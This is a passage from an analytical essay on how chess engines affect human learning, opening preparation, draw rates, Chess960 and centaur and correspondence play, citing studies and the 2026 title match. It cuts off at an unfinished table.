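The automatic tips alerted students that a good move existed, which is already a considerable help because in a real game nobody tells a player when to stop and think. The experiment had no group that used the platform without these alerts, so we don't know whether the students would have learned even more by having to notice such moments themselves.

### Why motivation helped and skill did not

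In the first week, students with the button used it about five times per game. By the twelfth week they used it 11 times, or once every three to four moves. Stronger players overused it too, and their strength did not reduce how much learning they lost. The platform probably contributed to this by matching the engine to each student's level, so stronger players kept facing positions they found hard and had as much reason to press the button as weaker players.

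Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost substantially less from having the button, though they still lost something. In Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani attributes this to students who played for enjoyment showing somewhat more restraint. But these students probably also played a lot of chess away from the platform, where there was no button, and this practice could have made up for some of what they missed. The researchers assigned the button at random but could not assign motivation, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

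### Slower learning, not lost skill

Both groups got better at chess. Glessmer reports that both also learned more than students who had not taken part and had no access to the platform. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two randomly chosen groups, because people who sign up for three months of extra training may be keener than those who don't. But it gives no sign that the button made anyone worse at chess than they would have been without the platform.

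This is perhaps less surprising given that, even in the last week, students with the button chose most of their moves themselves and received the same corrections as everyone else. The button slowed their learning, but the experiment found no sign of deskilling.

Some Western players who trained with chess computers may have become slightly worse at punishing blunders than they would have been with human partners, but they won more games overall. Neither study measures lost skill among grandmasters. Poulidis and colleagues studied club members who were still learning the game. Gaessler and Piezunka had grandmasters in their data, but they did not know who had trained with a computer, and for most of the period computers were too weak to replace a grandmaster's judgement.

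To find out whether grandmasters have lost any skill, researchers would have to test them without an engine on unfamiliar positions over several years, and record how they trained between tests. A simpler experiment would be to ask some of them to stop using engines for a few months. Professionals are unlikely to volunteer for that before an important tournament, although at least one has been doing something close to it.

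### Eight hours a day without a computer

Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan won the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who plays the world champion for the title. He scored 10 points out of 14 and did not lose a game. His trainer since January 2025 is Roman Vidonyak, who described their work to Shah (2026), in *Coach Roman Vidonyak*. They had held nine training camps of 10 to 14 days each, working eight hours a day at a board, without a computer or an engine. (Vidonyak puts the total at 140 or 160 days, which is more than nine camps of that length can add up to.)

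Vidonyak divides a grandmaster's ability into 17 skills, such as defence and endurance, and grades each from C minus to A plus. He has selected about 40,000 positions for training them and searches hundreds of new games every day for more. When a student makes a poor decision in a tournament, he looks for positions that test the same weakness. In one of Sindarov's games, Vidonyak blamed fatigue, because a tired player tends to exchange pieces and head for a safe ending instead of calculating further. He and Sindarov therefore train endurance. To improve Sindarov's defence, they worked through almost 200 defensive positions and played several of them out.

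He always trains two very strong players together, so that each has a sparring partner. Chess computers eased a shortage of sparring partners for club players, but the coach solves the same problem with another grandmaster. Sindarov told an interviewer in FIDE's *Javokhir Sindarov* that his earlier training was sometimes boring and that he would drift off into video games. In the camps, where students can't get the answer from an engine, he races the others to solve puzzles, and the eight hours pass quickly.

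Vidonyak says engines have helped him a lot, and that before they existed only an extremely strong grandmaster could have composed such precise exercises. The student never sees the engine, which the trainer uses before the camp to prepare the material. Sindarov also uses conventional opening preparation. His team worked out many lines before the Candidates, and during the event he mostly reread his files so he wouldn't forget them.

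Vidonyak compares himself to a football team's fitness coach and complains that most top grandmasters employ only an opening trainer. In his view, skills fade like muscles when a player stops exercising them, and learning opening moves all day does not exercise them. He does not present the camps as a defence against dependence on engines, but they guard against it because the student has to find every move without help.

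Sindarov's results show that a player can do this much work without an engine and reach the very top. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) reports that after six games of his match against the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, he was two points ahead with eight games to play. But one successful student, with nobody to compare him to, doesn't prove that the training works. Sindarov was an outstanding talent long before he met Vidonyak, and he beat a top-ten player at 15. Vidonyak also has a book on the way, which gives him a reason to speak well of his system.

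### Whether a ban in games keeps practice honest

The ban on engine help in tournament games might keep players from becoming dependent on engines. A player who relies on the engine in training would lose games, see their rating fall and change their habits. If so, other professions could protect their skills just by testing people regularly without AI.

The club experiment counts against this argument. Its tournament-style players knew that no button would be available at their club. One of them told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Even so, the players used the button more every week. Afterwards, 40% of the students who had the button said they would prefer future training with no tips, the most popular choice in that group. Glessmer reads this as a wish to have the temptation removed.

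Schools provide a larger test, because students sit exams without help. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* summarises research that followed students before and after they began using AI and compared them with students who had not yet started. Six months after starting, their homework scores had risen by 18% and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students could see the problem in their results every month, yet their scores did not recover. The full effect on entrance exams, a decline of 18 to 24%, took about two years to appear.

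This was not a randomised experiment, so students who started using AI early may have been heading for worse results anyway. The students also reported their own start dates. But the study supports the same main point as the chess experiment, that banning help in an exam doesn't stop people from using it while they prepare.

Professional players have stronger reasons than students to be careful, because a student who asks an engine for the answer loses a little progress, while a professional who can't play without one loses prize money and invitations. In Go, the benefits of training with engines did carry over into games without them. The ban on engines during games also works without relying on self-control, because players who never learn to find good moves on their own don't become grandmasters, or don't stay among the best for long. The top players would then be good at playing without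 help even if many others had spoiled their training with an engine.

That would keep the elite strong, but it offers little to a profession that needs most of its members to be competent. A hospital or an airline can't let large numbers of trainees fail and rely on the few who turn out well. It would have to shape how trainees practice, as the tips-only platform did by withholding the move until the student had tried to find one, and as Vidonyak does by leaving the computer out of the room. Hamsa Bastani suggests the milder step of making students wait 30 seconds before seeing a hint, or limiting the number of hints per session.

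## What engine preparation has done to competition

Sindarov trains without a computer, but he and his rivals use one to prepare their openings. Opening preparation depends on engines more than any other part of a professional's work. Critics blame it for too many draws in modern top-level chess and for making everybody play alike.

### From the engine to the board

A player starts preparing for a particular game by studying the opponent's past games and usual openings. The player and their helpers pick a line they expect to reach and run an engine at each point where it branches. They look for a move that the engine rates about as highly as the usual one but that few people have played. If the move appears in no recorded game, it is called a novelty. They then work out the opponent's plausible replies, find a good answer to each and save the analysis in a file.

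The file grows quickly. If the opponent has three sensible replies at every turn and the player prepares one answer to each, ten moves of preparation contain 3^10, or 59,049, lines. The team therefore cuts the branches it considers unlikely, and the player memorises the rest. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) measured how long players of different strengths stayed within known sequences in 76,562 games from 2008, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

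TechSpot reports that top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and both may know that the line leads to an equal position. This continues until one of them plays a move the other hasn't prepared for. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied 3.45 million games between players rated 2000 or above and found that after about the eighth to tenth move on each side, positions no longer recur often enough for people to memorise and analyse them. Professionals can get further because they prepare for one opponent at a time.

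The tenth game of the 2026 title match, on 6 December, is a good example of players running out of memorized moves. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), Gukesh played a queen move on move eight that was new at master level. Sindarov took some time and replied on move nine with a rook move intended to avoid whatever Gukesh had prepared. Gukesh then thought for more than twenty minutes about his tenth move. The game lasted 43 moves, so the players had to find most of their moves themselves. Sindarov made a questionable bishop move on move 16, and Gukesh replied with a strong sacrifice. On move 25 Gukesh missed his chance of a large advantage, and Sindarov held the draw.

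### Dependence without lost skill

Practically every professional depends on engines for preparation, in that their openings would be worse without one. No single player can easily stop using engines, because their opponents would keep using them. This dependence is different from a loss of skill, which would mean that players now choose worse moves in positions they have never seen.

Only moves played after the preparation ends can show whether players have lost skill. In the games that Bilalić and colleagues graded, the top 20 players' accuracy did not fall until 2020. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the scores probably include some memorised moves.

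Good preparation also saves time, which may matter as much as the position it leads to. In the first game of the 2026 match, Sindarov gained a considerable lead on the clock in a well-known ending of the Berlin Defence. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 1* (2026) credits Gukesh with precise moves under time pressure that kept the balance, and the game ended in a draw.

Relying on engines becomes a weakness when players memorise moves without understanding them. The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls this "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes the software play the engine's first choice. According to TechSpot, such a player looks strong while the opponent plays the expected moves, but can lose without knowing why once the opponent deviates.

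Better engines probably make this temptation stronger. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, write that players sometimes doubted engines in closed, strategic positions, until neural networks removed almost all of that doubt. Players then prepared by trying to understand the engine's evaluations rather than question them. The paper describes this change but does not measure it.

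### Twelve draws in 2018

Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played 12 classical games for the world title in 2018 and drew them all. Carlsen kept the title by winning the rapid tiebreak. Many people took the match as proof that perfect preparation had ruined classical chess.

The games don't support this very well. They took more than 50 hours in total, an average of over four hours each, which is longer than anyone needs to play memorised moves. The format also rewarded caution. Carlsen offered a draw from a promising position in the last classical game because he was the better rapid player and the tiebreak suited him.

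Long runs of draws are also older than engine preparation:

| Title match | Classical games | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov–Kasparov, 1984–85 | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi, 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Ding–Nepomniachtchi, 2023 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Gukesh–Sindarov, 2026, after ten games | 10 | 8 | 80% |

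The twelve straight draws in the 2018 title match were partly a fluke. Even if every game had an 80% chance of ending in a draw, only about one match in fifteen would start that way. Neural engines became available to everyone between 2018 and 2020, and the next three title matches had fewer draws. Matches this short can't establish a trend, but the results don't fit well with the idea that players could reliably avoid losing by preparing with engines.

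Sindarov led the 2026 match by two points with four games left, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026). After four draws, he won game five when Gukesh offered a queen exchange that led to a lost rook ending (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 5*, 2026). Preparing openings with an engine doesn't help a player with that kind of decision.

Tournaments give players more reason to take risks than matches do, since a string of draws rarely wins first prize. Sindarov won the 2026 Candidates with an unbeaten 10 out of 14, which means he won six games and drew eight, or 57%. As the winner, he probably drew less than the rest of the field. TechSpot writes that draw rates among top players have risen but gives no figures.

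### More draws among ordinary tournament players

Data on players below the elite is much better. Ben-Moshe and Genesove collected 3.9 million classical games played face to face between March 2015 and November 2023. Both players in each game were rated at least 1500, and most games were between players rated 1700 to 2300. They compared games from before March 2020 with games from September 2021 onward, leaving out the pandemic months in between.

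The share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%. It had been nearly flat before the pandemic and did not fall back afterwards. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, the draw rate was higher than in any month before the pandemic.

The rise in draws might have come from a change in who was playing, so the researchers also looked at about 165,000 games between pairs of players who had met in both periods with the same player having White. With ratings held constant, the share of draws in these games also rose by 4 percentage points.

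The increase was largest in the middle of the rating range. The figures below are for two players with equal ratings:

| Rating of both players | Chance of a draw before | Increase, in points | Earlier rating with similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 27% | 2.4 | 1906 |
| 2000 | 30% | 5.0 | 2144 |
| 2100 | 32% | 5.8 | 2223 |
| 2300 | 40% | 4.8 | 2382 |

The last column comes from a formula that Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted to the draws:

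equivalent earlier rating = 560 + 0.792 × current rating

Stronger players draw more often, so the researchers asked which earlier ratings would have produced the new draw rates. Their formula also accounts for more than 90% of the change in White's and Black's wins, although they did not fit it to wins. They took this as a sign that players at every level improved and that weaker players gained most.

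The 206-point gain at 1700 shouldn't be taken literally. Before the pandemic, evenly matched players rated 1900 drew only about two percentage points more often than those rated 1700. Because the draw rate changes so little with rating at this level, a small rise in draws looks like a large gain in strength.

Players' actual ratings hardly moved, because they depend only on the expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. If draws rise by 4 percentage points and wins and losses each fall by 2, the expected score stays the same (−2 + 4/2 = 0). Favourites did slightly worse. At an average rating of 2000, a player rated 200 points above the opponent won 5.2 percentage points less often than before.

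### Whether Stockfish caused the rise

The study does not isolate the effect of Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network. The program came out in September 2020, during the pandemic, and players had had it for almost a year by the time normal tournaments resumed. Any other lasting change during those months would produce the same jump, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove say they can't separate the engine's effect from such changes. They had only results, with no record of the moves, the openings or who used an engine.

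They do rule out some alternatives. Rustiness after the long break should have worn off, and they found no change in the draw rules that fits the timing. A few elite events introduced formats to discourage draws, which would have lowered the draw rate. A lasting change in habits is harder to exclude. Players spent a year competing online and may have come back with different openings or a different attitude to risk.

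Rating deflation could also explain the rise in draws, because it would make a player rated 2000 in 2022 stronger than one rated 2000 in 2019 without any help from engines. FIDE was worried enough about deflation to raise ratings below 2000 in March 2024, by 120 points at the 1700 level. But deflation usually builds up gradually, and the rise in draws was sudden. FIDE also added nothing at 2000 and above, where draws rose most.

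A better engine is a reasonable explanation for the increase in draws, but the increase doesn't prove that play improved, because cautious players also draw more. Grading the moves of the repeated pairs with an existing method would help separate the two explanations. The top 20's accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, just as draws were becoming more common among lower-ranked players, so we can't assume that the elite changed in the same way.

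### Choosing the second-best move

If both players have prepared the engine's best line, neither gains much from playing it. Professionals therefore often choose a slightly worse move that the opponent won't have studied. Peter Doggers, author of *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were now "going for surprises."

At the 2024 Candidates, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, with a move that engines had long rated as flawed, and he won. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commenting live, hadn't seen the move in 25 years. In another game at the event, Hikaru Nakamura tried a weaker, little-studied branch of a mainstream opening and only drew, TechSpot reports.

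The Lichess formula for winning chances gives a rough idea of when such a gamble is worthwhile. If the surprise weakens the player's position by 30 centipawns, the player's winning chance falls from 50% to about 47%. If the opponent then makes a mistake worth a full pawn, it rises to about 56%. The player's average winning chance therefore returns to 50% if the surprise causes such a mistake about three times in ten. Lappo and colleagues point out that some moves are weak only if the opponent finds the single good reply, which an unprepared opponent may miss.

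An engine's evaluation of a position as equal also doesn't show how hard it is to play. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, analysed about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how difficult the choices along the engine's main line would be for players of different levels. Experts faced less uncertainty than beginners overall, but theirs peaked in positions the engine rated nearly equal, which are also the positions where a surprise move carries the least risk.

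Surprise openings can backfire. In game nine of the 2026 match, Gukesh needed a win with Black and chose the Modern Defence, a combative sideline. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the game the most error-ridden of the match, and Sindarov missed several chances to win it. An engine would rate both players' moves poorly, but Gukesh's opening made sense because he was two points behind.

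### Faster games

Carlsen chose not to defend his title after 2021, citing a lack of motivation, and moved his attention to rapid and blitz. He still plays some slow chess and won the Norway Chess tournament in 2025. TechSpot's explanation is that players make more errors in fast games and preparation counts for less.

Fast chess surely reduces draws, but it is doubtful that it makes opening preparation less useful. A player who knows the first 15 moves saves minutes, which matter more when each side has only a few. A dubious surprise move also works better against an opponent who has no time to refute it. Fast chess probably reduces draws mainly because players make more mistakes, and they still use their opening files.

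### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 makes most prepared opening analysis unusable. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Chess960 Result and Develop Opening Themes* (2023) credits the former champion Bobby Fischer with inventing it to encourage creativity and reduce the role of memorised openings. Since about 2024, organisers have also promoted it as freestyle chess, a name previously used for the computer-assisted events of 2005 to 2008.

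In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king somewhere between the rooks. Each bishop has four possible squares, the queen then has six, and the two knights can be placed on the remaining five in ten ways. The king and rooks fill the last three squares in the only permitted order, so there are 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960 positions. A professional could prepare a few of them deeply but would rarely get to use that preparation.

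This makes Chess960 a natural test of skill without preparation. If mediocre players rank highly because of their engine files, they should drop down the rankings when the starting position is shuffled. A neural network trained by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* did badly on a similar test. It reached a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess, but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. A player rated 515 points below an opponent would be expected to score about 5% against them.

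Elite players in standard chess have remained among the best at Chess960, although their order changes. In April 2025 Carlsen won all nine of his games in a large open Chess960 tournament in Karlsruhe. Vincent Keymer, Carlsen and Levon Aronian, all elite players in standard chess, won the first three events of that year's Freestyle Chess Grand Slam, a Chess960 series. In the final of the 2019 Chess960 world championship, Wesley So beat Carlsen 13½–2½.

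These results suggest that top grandmasters don't owe their strength to memorised openings, but the evidence is weak. Organisers of the invitation events mostly choose players with high ratings in standard chess, so such players are likely to win. A proper test would measure how well standard ratings predict results in a big open field, and how many players place above or below their standard ranking.

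Measuring move quality would be harder. Errors in the first few moves might come from unfamiliar positions rather than weak calculation, since even professionals have played far less Chess960 than standard chess. The starting positions also vary in difficulty, as the title of *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) indicates, so researchers would have to compare players on the same ones.

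Changing the rules is a less thorough remedy. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes how AlphaZero learned several altered versions of chess, including one without castling. The Berlin Defence, a reliable way for Black to equalise, disappears in that version. But players would soon build opening files for a new game with a single starting position, because they could analyse it with engines as they do now.

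### Whether everyone plays alike

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people, mostly strong university players at a 2025 tournament in Bologna. Of these, 60% agreed that engines have made play more uniform. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

All the respondents also thought surprise still matters, and 80% agreed that one can recognise professional players from their moves alone. At least 40% must therefore believe both that play has become more uniform and that individual players remain recognisable. Both can be true if openings have converged but later decisions have not.

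Measurements of the first move show no loss of variety. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of games that begin with each move. It would be 4.32 bits if players used all 20 first moves equally. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives 1.87 bits for top-level play at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular moves. Entropy had been rising for five centuries. Lappo and colleagues found that the shares of first moves then stayed mostly constant up to 2019.

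Later in the opening, engines have narrowed players' choices in some lines and widened them in others. In one line of the Caro-Kann Defence, players largely abandoned a pawn exchange that was losing them games, and engine analysis confirmed that a different move was stronger. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a quiet pawn move at the side of the board, of a kind that engines popularised, spread quickly after top players had success with it and joined several established alternatives.

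Lappo and colleagues also found that, in some positions, players chose a move more often than expected when it was rare and less often when it was common. This pattern works against uniformity and fits the search for surprises, but it has limits at the very top. When White opened with the queen's pawn in the title matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, Black gave the same reply in all but one game.

The best evidence that engines themselves reduce variety comes from amateurs. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) measured opening diversity on Lichess before and after 42 site updates between 2020 and 2023. In the 15 days after the 24 updates that involved engine analysis, diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.19 after the other 18 updates and did not change significantly around randomly chosen dates. Players who had used the analysis more also became more likely to repeat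 an opening from their last five games.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the rise after updates unrelated to AI is hard to explain. The researchers suggest that puzzles and other training features broadened people's play, but it is odd that these would affect openings more than updates to the engine analysis did. They also classified an update as related to AI whenever its release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a crude test. Finally, amateurs who copy an engine's preferred opening face little risk that opponents will prepare for them personally, whereas professionals who become predictable are easier to prepare for.

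## Whether a human still adds anything to an engine

The few events that let people use engines during games can test whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone. Twenty years ago, the combination was probably stronger. It is hard to tell whether it still is, because almost all games in the main form of chess that allows engine help now end in draws.

### Kasparov's experiment and the freestyle events

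In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both men could consult a computer during play, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. León hosted more such events for top players until 2002.

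The eight freestyle tournaments, played online from 2005 to 2008, removed the remaining restrictions. People could enter alone or in teams, with as many computers as they liked, and a program could enter without a human. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs, humans playing with engines, consistently took first place, even though engines were already stronger than any human.

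The most famous result came from the first tournament, in 2005. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with national ratings of about 1700 and 1400, used three ordinary computers and several engines to win against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

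The tournament proves that an amateur team can win, but a single result can't show whether that is usual. In a knockout between eight equally strong teams, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning. If the engines were all similar and the humans made little difference, an amateur team would win now and then by luck. Nobody measured the quality of the winners' process. Kasparov inferred it from their win, which a good opening file or a lucky pairing could also have produced.

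There is better evidence for part of Kasparov's claim. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe a 2022 study in which Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared people's results in ordinary tournaments with the same people's results as centaurs and found no correspondence. Strong players therefore had no visible advantage as centaurs, which fits Kasparov's story. The finding doesn't show what made someone a good centaur, but Krakowski and colleagues guessed that it was technical skills such as data analysis and configuring the engine.

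### Freestyle teams against computers alone

Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared freestyle teams with computers by grading their moves instead of counting wins. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A performance is one entrant's games in one event, or in a ten-game segment of a longer engine match, and must include at least 100 moves.

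For each performance, Regan ran Stockfish 4 to a depth of 19 and calculated the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, the average error per move, and the same error adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was. He made this adjustment because players make bigger errors in lopsided positions. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

If humans had made no difference, freestyle entrants would have taken about half of the top places in each ranking. When ranked by share of matching moves, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the two error rankings, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

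These results are compatible, because an entrant can match Stockfish very often and still lose a lot on the remaining moves. But average error is closer to what decides games, so the study supports centaurs less strongly than the 85 out of 100 suggests.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the freestyle teams. Most of the computers that did well on the error measures came from CEGT, a group that tests engines, and its matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle entrants had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Programs could also enter freestyle events alone, so some of the 850 performances may involve no human. Both problems would make any human contribution look smaller than it was.

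Regan was more concerned about the choice of judge. In a 2010 version of the study he had graded the moves with Rybka 3, which may have favored the freestyle teams because many of them had used earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 avoids most of this problem because only its ancestor, under a different name, existed in 2005–2008. But Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less time than the players had taken. Regan argues that it can still compare large groups of moves, even if it misjudges individual ones. The freestyle games ended in 2008, however, and engines have improved enormously since then.

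### What the human did

Centaurs made three main contributions: they chose the openings, decided between engines that disagreed, and told the engine which lines deserved a deeper look.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, described how he prepared his openings. Like a tournament professional, he would search an opponent's old games for lines nobody had tested against them. This worked while such research took a lot of work and stayed private. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) lists the tools that have since made it widely available. One database stores the analysis that ChessBase users have run on their computers, and another gives an evaluation of every opening move. Opponents have also learned to choose openings so solid that no amount of research gets White an advantage. Morrow already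 called some openings "dead" in 2018.

The second job, choosing between engines, mattered when several were about equally good but had different weaknesses. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human usually contributed a choice of program, not chess judgement. This stopped making sense once the engines became strong enough. Neural networks brought back some variety because they evaluate positions differently from older programs, but a program can now do the choosing. A DeepMind team combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

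Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this second job without any humans. Their team consisted of Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves, and the self-taught engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, with these results when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

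| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Manager using a shallow Stockfish search | 48% |
| Manager using deeper Stockfish searches, at best | 50% |
| Manager trained on the results of the team's own games | 54% |
| "Oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

The manager with the deepest search would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself, yet it was hardly better at choosing between its teammates' moves than the manager with the shallow search. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it preferred moves that only a very strong player could follow up correctly. The trained manager wasn't shown the two suggested moves. It had learned from experience which teammate to rely on in each kind of position, and this helped more than skill at chess. This gives some support to the idea that weak players could be good centaurs.

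But the benefit disappeared as the gap in strength between the partners widened. When the researchers kept Maia at a rating of 1900 and replaced Leela with stronger versions, the managers still helped a little at a moderate gap but not at larger ones. The oracle kept finding moves where the weaker partner was right, but it had exact information about how the opponent would reply, which no human has. So a weaker partner may still help in a few positions, but nobody has a good way of recognizing them.

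Simple rules no longer identify these positions. In 1982 Kopec and Bratko found that computers were better at tactics and humans at positional questions, especially those involving pawns. A centaur of that period could have followed a rule such as "trust the machine in a tactical fight and yourself in a quiet position." Shoresh and Loewenstein tested 15 familiar features of a position, including the number of pieces and the freedom of the king, and none predicted well when the trained manager would prefer the human-like partner. They also trained a manager that could only add up weighted features, and it chose the same partner every time.

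The third job, directing the search, lasted longest. Because an engine drops most branches early, a person can help by making it look again at one it has dropped. Morrow plays out the engine's suggestions, examines the positions they lead to, then goes back and makes the engine analyse his own ideas. He sometimes sorts the options by type, studying all the pawn moves first, then all the knight moves. In 2007 he was one of about 20 people who played a correspondence game against the former world champion Gert Jan Timmerman. They divided the branches among themselves, and Timmerman, analysing alone, eventually missed a line that would have saved the game.

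In an older game that Edwards describes, engines recommended castling for White because it kept an extra pawn. But that led to a drawn ending, since Black could block the position permanently. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines of the time to find, but a person who understood the blockade didn't need to calculate that far.

Edwards tried something similar in the 32nd world championship final, which began in 2020. He wanted to provoke Sergey Osipov, who was playing Black, into advancing a particular pawn, and he moved his pieces back and forth for more than 40 moves until Osipov did. He thinks he could have forced the pawn to advance further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw. He tried another plan and drew. Edwards now thinks slow manoeuvring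 like this may be the last thing a human can contribute.

### Correspondence chess is nearly all draws

Correspondence chess is the best remaining test because everyone may use engines and has days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs its world championship, and the American league CCLA has published the results of the first 32 finals:

| Final | Years | Draws | Share |
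|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–08 | 72 of 105 | 69% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 112 of 136 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 of 136 | 88% |

Ordinary engines on good hardware seem to have been enough to make wins disappear, though Edwards blames neural engines. Draws had already reached 88% in the 27th final, which ended in 2014, and they peaked in a final that finished in 2019, before Stockfish had a neural network.

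The small drop in the 32nd final is misleading too. One player lost 13 of his 16 games, and those were most of the 17 games that anyone won. Without him, about 97% of the games were draws. He may have stopped playing. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member checked a couple of lost games, apparently his, and found the final positions were even.

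Edwards won that title with two wins and 14 draws. By his own account, one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

In the 33rd final, 55 games had finished by late November 2023, all of them drawn (Jouni, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). A month later there were nine wins, but only because Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, had died on 7 December with games unfinished. The final ended in 2025 with ten joint champions, most of whom probably shared the title because they had an unfinished game against Dronov when he died.

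Even a clear winner may not have played better than the others. Suppose 17 equal players meet in a final and 90% of the games are draws. By a rough calculation, somebody will finish with at least two more wins than losses in about five finals out of six, and with at least three more in about one out of three. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows that Dronov won it with three wins and 13 draws, so luck could explain the result. Luck is a much less likely explanation for all three of his titles, the first in 2010, so something about Dronov or his equipment was probably better.

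### Human guidance or more computing power

Correspondence players tend to believe they still steer the analysis. Morrow said in 2018 that copying the engine's moves would earn a player a fairly decent rating but would never take them to the top. He had used the same computer since 2008, which suggests his results didn't come from superior hardware. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread explains why human steering might help: an engine doesn't play much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, but a person can use the extra time to play much better.

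The opposite view is that a more powerful computer would do everything the human does. Pointing an engine to a neglected move helps because its search is limited, and a faster machine would examine more of those moves unprompted. On this view, Edwards' rook move saved computing time, which has since become more plentiful.

The players' opinions can't settle whether a human still adds anything to an engine. In 2018, Morrow predicted that programs like AlphaZero and Leela wouldn't catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, but five years later Edwards thought such engines had changed everything.

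The draws don't show whether a human still adds anything, either. If a decent PC is enough to avoid losing, neither a brilliant human nor a huge computer can beat an opponent who has one. According to Jouni, one player in the 33rd final, Tansel Turgut, "obviously" had a machine that could run 256 threads. He finished as one of the ten joint champions. His extra hardware gave him no visible advantage, so a real human contribution could also fail to show up in the results.

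An experiment could separate the two explanations. Four versions of the same engine would play against the same strong opponent:

- the engine alone
- the engine alone with ten times the computing power
- the engine with an experienced correspondence player directing the analysis
- the engine with a beginner directing it

The games would have to start from positions where one side is in some trouble, so that good play makes the difference between a draw and a loss. If the expert's team beat the plain engine but not the one with ten times the computing power, the human would be useful only as a substitute for hardware. If it beat both, the human would be adding something that the extra computing power doesn't. The beginner's team's results would show whether the human's contribution depends on knowing chess.

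Such an experiment would need far more games than any championship provides. If 90% of games are draws, it takes about 1,000 games to detect an advantage of one percentage point in the score. A world championship final has 136 games and takes two years or more. Starting from difficult positions or allowing hours per game instead of days per move would reduce the number needed.

Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, might also leave more room for winning. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports that the seven-player final of a correspondence event ended in June 2026 with a single winner, though that could be luck here too.

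### When overriding the engine does harm

An extra source of advice can't make a team worse if the team ignores it. A human partner becomes harmful when they replace the engine's move with their own and are usually wrong. The average effect of one override is

effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

where p is the chance that the human's move is better than the engine's, the gain is how much it helps when it is better, and the loss is how much it hurts when it is worse. If the gain and the loss are equal, the person has to be right more than half the time to be useful.

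In this invented example, a player overrides the engine five times a game, and each override raises or lowers the team's expected score by 2 percentage points.

| | With an older engine | With a modern engine |
|---|---|---|
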